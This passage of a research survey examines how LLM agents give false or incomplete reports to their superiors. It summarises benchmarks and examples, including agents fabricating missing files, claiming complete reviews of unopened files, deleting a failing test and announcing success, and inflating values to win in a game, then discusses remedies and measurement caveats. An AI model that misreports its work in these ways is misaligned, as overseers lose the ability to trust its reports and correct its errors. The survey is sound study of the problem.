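The manager's reviews mostly did not contradict its decisions. Only 224 of 1,080 reviews had both a clearly positive or negative tone and a change in the trader's capital. In these, praise accompanied a rise 129 times and a cut 66 times, while criticism accompanied a cut 24 times and a rise 5 times. Tone matched the change in capital more often than expected by chance. The main risk was that mild reviews understated the consequences. For example, the manager cut one trader's capital from 1.50 to 1.20 while expressing appreciation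 for the trader's contribution. This mildness may come from the model's training rather than its position in the hierarchy. The researchers suggest testing this with a second model and a different manager prompt.

In this version, the traders had an incentive to lie because the manager allocated capital based on their reports, but they misreported their positions in only 4 of 1,200 decisions. In a second version, a fixed rule set budgets based on what the traders had actually done, so they could gain nothing by lying. They misreported their positions in 23 of 1,200 decisions. The incentive did not produce more lies in this model, although there were too few lies to show how it affected the traders.

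## False and incomplete reports to a superior

The simulated traders rarely lied to their manager about their positions, even when lying could have gained them capital. Agents misreport their work far more often when a tool breaks or a job is long and tedious, even without a reward for doing so.

Upward deception is a false or misleadingly incomplete report by an agent to the person or agent it works for. The idea comes from research on human organisations, where subordinates hide failures from their superiors to look good or avoid punishment. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define it for language models with a formula. If g is the task, τ the full record of what the agent did and R its final report, upward deception occurs when

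Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where Φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In other words, the report makes a failed task look successful.

This definition also covers honest mistakes. Suppose a builder has labelled a Linux machine "Windows", and a subagent reports in good faith that the tests pass on Windows. The formula counts this as deception because the task failed but was reported as a success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a narrower criterion. An agent overclaims if its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. By this criterion the subagent did not overclaim, because nothing it had seen contradicted its report.

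### Telling false reports apart

Three kinds of evidence help distinguish deception from similar behaviour: what the agent had observed when it wrote the report, whether the report changes when the agent's incentives change, and whether the agent corrects itself when asked. The table shows possible results of these tests in four cases from the release example.

| Case | What the agent had observed | With a different reward | When asked | Reading |
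|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent can't open the crash log but reports its contents | An error message | Same report | Admits that it never opened the log | Upward deception |
| The log arrives cut off without a warning, and the subagent fills in the rest | A log that stops halfway | Same report | Repeats the invented lines | Invention to fill a gap |
| The subagent tests on the mislabelled machine | Nothing wrong | Same report | Stands by its report | Honest error |
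| The team lead drops "only on Windows" from a two-line summary | The full finding | Same summary | Supplies the finding at once | A summary that leaves out too much |

The last case would be strategic distortion if the team lead dropped the finding only when its score depended on shipping today. Upward deception doesn't require such an incentive. In the crash-log case, the subagent hides a failure it has seen, whether or not it gains anything.

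*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for fictitious or erroneous operations that arise within the agent itself, a definition that could cover both the unopened log and the cut-off one. Developers' tests make finer distinctions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives separate scores for intentional deception of users, important omissions, misrepresented files or tool outputs, and false claims of completion.

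Asking the agent is the weakest of the three tests. According to Anthropic, people who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made confident, unsupported claims, which it often retracted theatrically. A retraction shows that the model can recognize an error once someone points it out, but the model may not have noticed it when writing the report.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked. The tasks were of five types, apparently 40 of each, in areas such as medicine, law and economics. The instructions contained no pressure to succeed and no request to deceive. GPT-5 judged the final answers and counted a guess or simulated result as honest if the agent disclosed it.

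| Task | What counted as a false report | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file with a broken tool | Answering without mentioning the failure or another source | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| Read a file that lacks the answer | Answering without mentioning the gap or another source | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi-k2) |
| Read an unreadable file that has a similar one beside it | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
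| Download a file without a download tool, then do a second task | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model) |
| Download a file that doesn't exist, then do a second task | Not mentioning that the file is missing | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (a DeepSeek model) |

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those where the requested file did not exist. GPT-5 also often wrote such files but usually labelled them as synthetic.

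The logs show that at least some of these agents had seen the failure. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the files lacked the answer, it is less certain that the agent knew its report was false, since it may have misread an ambiguous document and believed its answer. Each rate is based on about 40 tasks, so differences of less than 20 percentage points between two models could be due to chance.

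Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models that had done badly. The table shows how often the agents failed to report the problem before and after each change.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-k2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No second task after the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
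| No hints about the file's contents | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| An explicit order not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

Telling agents not to guess helped a lot, but they still left between a quarter and a half of the failures unreported. The effect of the answer format matters for teams of agents because their builders often require fixed formats. If a subagent may reply only "A", "B", "C" or "D", it has no permitted way to report that it couldn't open the file. Removing the second task made agents more likely to admit a failed download but did not reduce the number of files they fabricated.

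One suggested cause is that the error messages were too easy to treat as minor glitches. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much a model's honesty depends on what the tool reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up values such as a bank balance in fictional company systems, with a tool that never returned a usable one. If the tool reported an error, the model was never dishonest under a typical business prompt. If the tool reported success but put "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model replied dishonestly 45% of the time, either by stating a value it didn't have or by inventing a reason for withholding one.

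These results are hard to reconcile with those from the broken file readers, which also returned error messages. Perhaps they differ because a model can guess a plausible drug dose or pick one of four options, but has no basis for guessing the balance of an invented account.

### From a human superior to a senior agent

In these experiments the superior was a person. A senior agent is in much the same position, since it usually sees only the final report. It also tends to impose the conditions that made the problem worse, such as fixed formats and chains of tasks. But few people would read a subagent's whole record, while a senior agent's software can do so in seconds.

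The best evidence on delegation comes from OverclaimBench, in which Smyth and colleagues asked 12 newer models to review 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a software team's backlog. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program counted a file as opened if at least one of its distinctive lines had reached the agent's context.

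Agents reviewing collections of files left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, either because it claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 77%, but a reader of their reports would know to look further. The researchers made the collections large and scattered after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably, so the rates don't describe ordinary work.

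In a second experiment, six of the models did the same reviews with subagents either forbidden or required.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews with a misleading report | 46.0% | 30.5% |

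Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports because more reviews were complete. But when a gap remained, the lead agent was less likely to disclose it. Most of this change came from the Claude models, whose rate of nondisclosure rose from 65% to 88%. The GPT models' rate was already above 90%.

A lead agent may unknowingly report incomplete work as complete. Suppose it divides 100 files among five subagents, and one of them skips three files but reports that its part is done. The lead then tells the user in good faith that the review is complete. The program combined everything the lead and its subagents had read, so its verdicts do not show whether a subagent concealed the skipped files or the lead left them out of its report. Comparing each subagent's report with the files it opened, and then the lead's report with those of its subagents, would show which agent was responsible.

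Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had preliminary evidence that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. A draft of the safety assessment left this evidence out. The omission came up when Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft against the company's internal records. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to cover teams of agents in future assessments, but it did not publish how often Opus 5 passes on unverified claims.

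In real use, serious cases seem to be much rarer than in the benchmarks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the work. Another deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its private reasoning, and announced "Integration Tests Converted". Milder misreports are presumably more common. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of users' complaints concerned an agent that gave a false account of its own actions.

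Many false reports about code look more like unjustified confidence than concealment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding. The agent had made the change but had not checked whether the page displayed all the findings, and the page still requested only 100 results at a time.

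Signs of self-interest are clearer when an agent gains from misleading another. In a game in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent saw the true values of several targets and reported values to a second agent, which chose first and left the rest to the informed agent. Across eight runs, 72 of the informed agent's 128 reports gave false values, and at least 37.5% were false in every run. The second agent chose targets whose values had been inflated, which left valuable ones for the first. Random errors would not favour the sender like this. However, the two agents were competing for the same targets, so the result is weak evidence of how a subagent would behave when it has nothing to gain from its senior agent's mistake.

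### A misleading account that no agent planned

A team can also mislead its superiors without any agent inventing anything. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated repair company with five agents in charge of operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk. An important customer, a medical firm, had an outage. The agents learned about it over several rounds, and all of them received the decisive evidence in about the fifth.

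Each agent retold the problem in terms of its own job. The finance agent wrote about the timing of a release but did not mention the decision to hold it for approval. The engineering agent read this and described the release sequence without mentioning the hold. The operations agent then marked the repair as being monitored. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause of the problem.

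After the decisive evidence appeared, the agents wrote five more accounts consistent with their earlier ones. They also kept stopped the clock that measured the outage against the repair time promised to the customer, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit. The agents' written reasons contradicted the clock entry.

The results of the three tests are mixed. In the early rounds, the cause was lost through a series of summaries that each left out a little. After the fifth round, the agents had access to the facts, so by the criterion of Smyth and colleagues the later records were false claims, like a false "review complete". Pressure from the company's leadership made no difference, which counts against strategic distortion.

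When a single agent handled the same events, its account did not drift. That agent had no narrow role, saw all the information itself and had no colleagues' accounts to build on, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. The essay also gives no failure rate, and its author had discarded several earlier scenarios in which the team stayed truthful, so it shows only that a team can drift in this way. One discarded scenario suggests that a lasting memo that all five agents can read and edit would help, because it made the problem too easy for them.

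### Does deception need intent?

Researchers disagree about whether to call such reports deception. Guo and colleagues use the term but don't claim that the agents intend to deceive. They suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents fall back on giving such answers when a tool fails. Smyth and colleagues use the term overclaiming and leave intent out of the definition, while Anthropic counts only intentional cases as deception of users.

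Leaving intent out makes good practical sense. A report that leads a senior agent to ship a broken program does the same harm whatever the intent behind it, and researchers can compare a report with a record much more easily than they can establish what a model intended. This approach also fits Sobel's view that deception depends on how the receiver interprets a message.

False reports with different causes need different remedies. In one OverclaimBench task, agents had to check a mathematical proof that contained a faulty step. Some approved the proof and reported the faulty step in its correct form. They also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. These agents may have described the familiar proof they expected instead of the one in the file. A second reader with a different approach might catch that mistake. The agent that deleted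 a test and announced success had already written the truth in its reasoning, so a program that compared reasoning with reports could catch the false report.

Training can also make it hard to tell whether an agent overclaims out of habit or in pursuit of an aim. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming. Graders may have seen only the final reports and preferred those that claimed complete success, in which case training directly rewarded false claims. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never taught them to distinguish what they did from what they reported. In either case, changing the reward named in an agent's prompt might not change its reports, even though past rewards had shaped them. To detect the influence of past rewards, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different graders and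 compare their reports.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to give the agent an explicit way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to write "FAILED" whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. This lowered the rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%, whereas telling the model to check the tool's output, without the status line, lowered it only to 6.5%. The status line also worked with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

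This seems to conflict with the finding that required formats make agents less honest. Formats probably have that effect when they leave no place to report failure. A field for failure lets an agent that failed fill in the form truthfully.

However, every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction makes an agent reject good data, which builders would need to know.

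A second approach is to attach evidence to claims, which helped in the chains of five agents that passed on each claim with its source. *Gamma* (2026), a memory system for robots, also has a verifier compare each claim with the camera images before the claim takes effect. The verifier can accept, correct or reject the claim, or hold it back and check again later. In one case an agent reported that a stroke ran clockwise, but the path bulged the other way at 61 of its 65 points.

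Independent checks work best when a program can do them. A model that reads only the finished report has little evidence to judge it by. Sethi and colleagues cite a study in which no model judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OverclaimBench determined which files an agent had opened using only its tool calls. A builder could run the same check on every subagent and attach the list of unopened files to its report. This would catch skipped files but not careless reading of the opened ones.

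Developers have also tried rewarding agents for admitting failure. After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions. GPT-5 disclosed the problem in every task where the file did not exist, but concealed the failure in 72.5% of the tasks where only the download tool was missing. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Those reviews were tedious but possible to finish, so the models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that they stopped early. Neither study compared its models with versions that lacked the training, so the reward may still have helped.

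Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports similarly uneven progress. Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than earlier Claude models, but it is more willing than other recent Claude models to say something it knows is false when its standing instructions ask for that and the harm seems low. In a team of agents, the senior agent or the system's builder writes those instructions, so a subagent's honesty can depend on what its superior asks it to say.

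## How far the experiments can be trusted

Researchers have used six main methods to study messages between agents. Each method can settle some questions but not others.

| Method | Example | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated traces | The failure counts in MAST | Shows what goes wrong in working systems | Does not show what would have happened if one step had been different |
| Transmission chains | A news article retold 100 times | Distinguishes steady drift from accidents | The agents only pass text on, while working agents can often check the source |
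| Synthetic tasks with an exact best answer | The two connector types | Shows whether the message or its reader was at fault | The designer decides in advance which facts matter |
| Controlled changes to one message | Removing the names attached to a list of facts | Identifies a cause | Misses effects that build up over a long exchange |
| Economic games | Crawford and Sobel's game | States exactly what each side gains | The payoff in the prompt may differ from what training taught the agent to pursue |
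| Open-ended simulations | The repair company with the outage | Can reveal failures that nobody planned | Too much changes at once to identify a cause |

The methods work best together. In the group orders studied by Paliskara and colleagues, records showed that agents often ordered before reading the latest request. Reruns with changed software then confirmed that reading first improved the results.

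Traces come closest to ordinary work, but people read them differently. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators each picked the step at which a run went wrong. All three picked the same step in 73.9% of 536 runs, but they agreed on the kind of failure in only 52.2%. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators marked 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked as a failure, and 56.1% had only one mark. These figures imply that a second annotator would confirm a given mark slightly less than half the time. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed their differences until they agreed on every label, which gives later researchers a single set of labels but hides how uncertain some of them are.

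Annotators who know that a run failed can also easily find fault with almost any step. To guard against this, Pitre and colleagues had a model label their successful debates without telling it how they had ended. Their human annotators described 200 failed debates in their own words before seeing the list of categories. Comparisons between systems also need caution because, as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, some of MAST's labels can apply only where agents communicate. For example, an agent that receives no messages cannot be labelled as ignoring one.

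### Instructions that create the effect

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how often researchers' own prompts produce the behaviour they report. It checks 576 language-model simulations of human groups against six principles. Agents should have different backgrounds (profile), respond to one another and not just to figures from the researcher (interaction), and remember earlier rounds (memory). The prompt should not push them towards the expected result (minimal control) or reveal what the experiment is about (unawareness), and researchers should compare the outcome with data on real people (realism). The paper finds that 91.1% of the simulations violate at least one principle.

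The paper applies these principles only to claims about human society. A team of identical agents may be a poor model of a town and still be an ordinary team for writing software. The two principles about prompts apply more widely, because any researcher studying agents' default behavior has to avoid telling them what to do.

One of the paper's five replications repeats a telephone game in which 15 agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo passed on a text. The original study had told agents to be as accurate as possible. The replication ran 100 chains with this instruction, 100 with no directions about accuracy, and 100 with instructions to be as inaccurate as possible. The texts lost similarity to the original significantly faster without directions than with the instruction to be accurate. Distortion still occurred, but the high accuracy in the original study had depended on the prompt.

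The paper also reports no significant difference between chains without directions and chains told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), but this does not show that the two behave alike. The estimated difference was 0.044, with a margin of error of about 0.05, while the significant effect of removing the accuracy instruction was 0.011, with a margin of about 0.005. If both estimates measure the same thing, the test was too imprecise to rule out a difference several times larger than that effect.

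The replication found that asking for accuracy helps, which is useful to anyone building these systems. A working subagent always has instructions, so any figure for lost information describes a model together with its prompt. This applies to the relay whose first agent was told not to answer the question, and to the hidden-profile groups that were limited to replies of one or two sentences.

Removing an instruction doesn't always remove the whole effect. In another replication, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing a false news story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In a simulation of friendship networks, a few agents still collected very many friends after a complete redesign.

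Agents may also recognise an experiment. Six recent models correctly identified the aim of a simulation from its prompts 65.2% of the time, and 84.2% of the time for strategic games and social dilemmas. A model that recognises Crawford and Sobel's game could recite the textbook solution, so its answer would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it writes an ordinary report to a senior agent.

### A decoder that misread the messages

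An error in the decoder nearly led Hasani Balyani and colleagues to a false conclusion in their test of language models as biased senders. The decoder, which served as the receiver, took the first number in each message and converted it into an estimate of the true value with a single linear function. This worked as long as the senders wrote plain numbers such as 0.62.

When the researchers told the senders how many intervals the equilibrium had, the messages changed. Some gave a range, such as 0.51 to 0.74, and others only a label, such as "Interval 7". The decoder read the range as 0.51 and the label as 7, and put both on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, these two messages describe neighbouring intervals, but the decoder gave the second a value almost 14 times the first.

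At that bias, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages gave the exact equilibrium intervals. The equilibrium has seven intervals and scores 0.53 for information on a scale from 0 to 1, but the decoder scored GPT-5.5's messages at 0.17 and found only two intervals. Messages that mostly matched the equilibrium therefore looked almost uninformative.

The corrected decoder reads a range as its midpoint, reads a plain number as before, and replaces a label with the average true value from other messages with the same label. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54, with six intervals. The researchers also added a check that fits nothing to the data. It searches each message for a range and tests whether the range matches an equilibrium interval to within 0.005 and contains the true value. This check can't repeat the decoder's mistake, but it gives no credit for a correct label without numbers.

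Another program, which counted the intervals, could never report more than two. It chose the number of intervals that minimised the total squared error plus a penalty of 5.3 per interval. For a sender that reveals the exact truth in each of 200 messages, one interval leaves a squared error of about 16.7, two leave 4.2 and three leave 1.9. The third interval reduces the error by 2.3 but adds 5.3 in penalties, so the program stops at two. The researchers rescaled the penalty and now test such programs first on artificial senders whose intervals they know, which would have exposed the fault before any model had sent a message.

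### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If a team makes better release decisions than a single agent, but only the team has a Windows machine, the machine could explain the whole difference. Ao and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare designs only when both have the same outside evidence and the same limit on what reaches the deciding agent. Any extra search result, tool output or shared workspace counts as a change in information rather than organisation.

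The rule follows from their theorem on networks. If all the agents start from the same evidence, no arrangement can outperform the best writer-reader pair with the same message limit. The limit can make a large difference. If a crash has four equally likely causes, a one-bit message can at best narrow them to two, so the reader will name the right one half the time. With two bits, the reader can always be right. A team with a larger limit may therefore win even if it is worse organised.

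If a team's messages have a maximum length, the team may do worse than a single agent only because the messages are too short, since the single agent decides directly from the evidence. To isolate the effect of organisation, a researcher could have the single agent write a report to the same deciding agent as the team, with the same maximum length.

A fair comparison of real agents also requires them to use similar amounts of computation, which equal token caps do not guarantee. In the test by Tran and Kiela, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220–290 as a single agent and 480–570 as a sequential team. The researchers then told the single agent to weigh possible interpretations of the question before answering. On one set of questions, with a cap of 2,000, the ordinary single agent scored 33.4%, a debating team 34.9%, and the single agent with the extra instruction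 36.9%. These differences may be partly chance, but adding a few lines to the prompt changed which design scored higher.

Some studies acknowledge that they don't control for such differences. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares seven set-ups that made different numbers of model calls and used different numbers of tokens, so its results describe complete systems and don't isolate the effect of adding an agent. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that RI-Bench has no matching condition without a hierarchy. A model that leaves out the limits witnesses put on their testimony when it acts as a committee chair might also leave them out when summarising the testimony for its own use.

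### Language models as graders

Reading thousands of transcripts takes people too long, so researchers often have a language model grade them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends that people grade a sample too. The sample gives the grader's sensitivity q₁, the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity q₀, the share of clean cases it clears. If a share θ of reports is truly misleading, the grader will flag a share p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so

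θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 20% of reports as dishonest, correcting for its errors gives a true share of about 14%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction is unstable with small samples and can fail when the grader's accuracy differs between models. If the grader's specificity were 95% on a second model's reports, the same 20% would mean a true share of 20%. A researcher who used one correction for both models would wrongly conclude that they were equally honest.

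High accuracy can also hide missed cases when most labels are negative. If only 6% of reports were misleading, a grader that never flagged anything would be 94% accurate. Researchers therefore often also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. According to *Ask Your Advisor*, the grader in MAST had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77.

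*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested graders on 60 items that two people had labelled, settling their disagreements. A grader passed only if it reached a kappa of at least 0.70 and people rejected no more than 15% of the lies it reported. It had to meet both conditions on the 30 items used to develop the grading prompt and again on 30 new ones. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. Sixty items are enough to rule out a poor grader, but too few to measure a good one's error rate precisely.

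Long records are especially hard to grade. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), models agreed well with people on whether an agent had read a file, but had more trouble judging whether it had followed its instructions, because this meant tracing its actions through a long log.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of grader. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six models judged whether the prompts steered the agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash found no steering in 73.1% of the simulations, while GPT-5.6 Terra found none in 28.0%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the six models' average kappa with human judgement was 0.49. The paper's finding that about half of the prompts steer the agents is therefore only a rough estimate. Human judgement may also be an unreliable standard. In RI-Bench, agreement among the human annotators was only slight for the court rulings and fair for the parliamentary reports.

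### Few runs and few models

An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation with 60,000 runs on a set of coding tasks. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites estimates that detecting a two-point gain on these tasks takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Other small gains, such as HTN-Orchestrate's 2.45 points on web research, may also need many runs to confirm. In HiddenBench, the score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when the software added every agent's facts to that agent's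 first message, which is far too large a rise to be chance variation.

Repeating an experiment with one model does not show how other models behave. The simulated trading firm, for example, ran on a single model. Models can behave very differently under the same rules. In the Hierarchical Game, groups of Claude agents always contributed to the common pool, while groups of Qwen agents never did.

### Results on older models

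Many studies describe models that developers have already replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among the 2026 publications whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release. Journals' review times were not the main cause, because 80.6% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release and had usable dates were already out of date when the journal received them.

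*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in published papers with the best models available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general ability, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that stated when they had run their tests, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the 10.45-point figure may partly reflect how the researchers estimated missing dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date. Both studies draw heavily on applied fields such as medicine, and the figures for research on agents may differ.

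The data processing inequality holds for any model, but measured failure rates can rise or fall quickly with newer models. The ethics gap between teams and single agents on consulting tasks almost disappeared between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 at giving each subagent the right information.

The telephone replication has the same weakness because it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Its results cannot show how much a current model would distort a text without an instruction to be accurate. Repeating all 300 chains with a current model would take only 4,500 messages.
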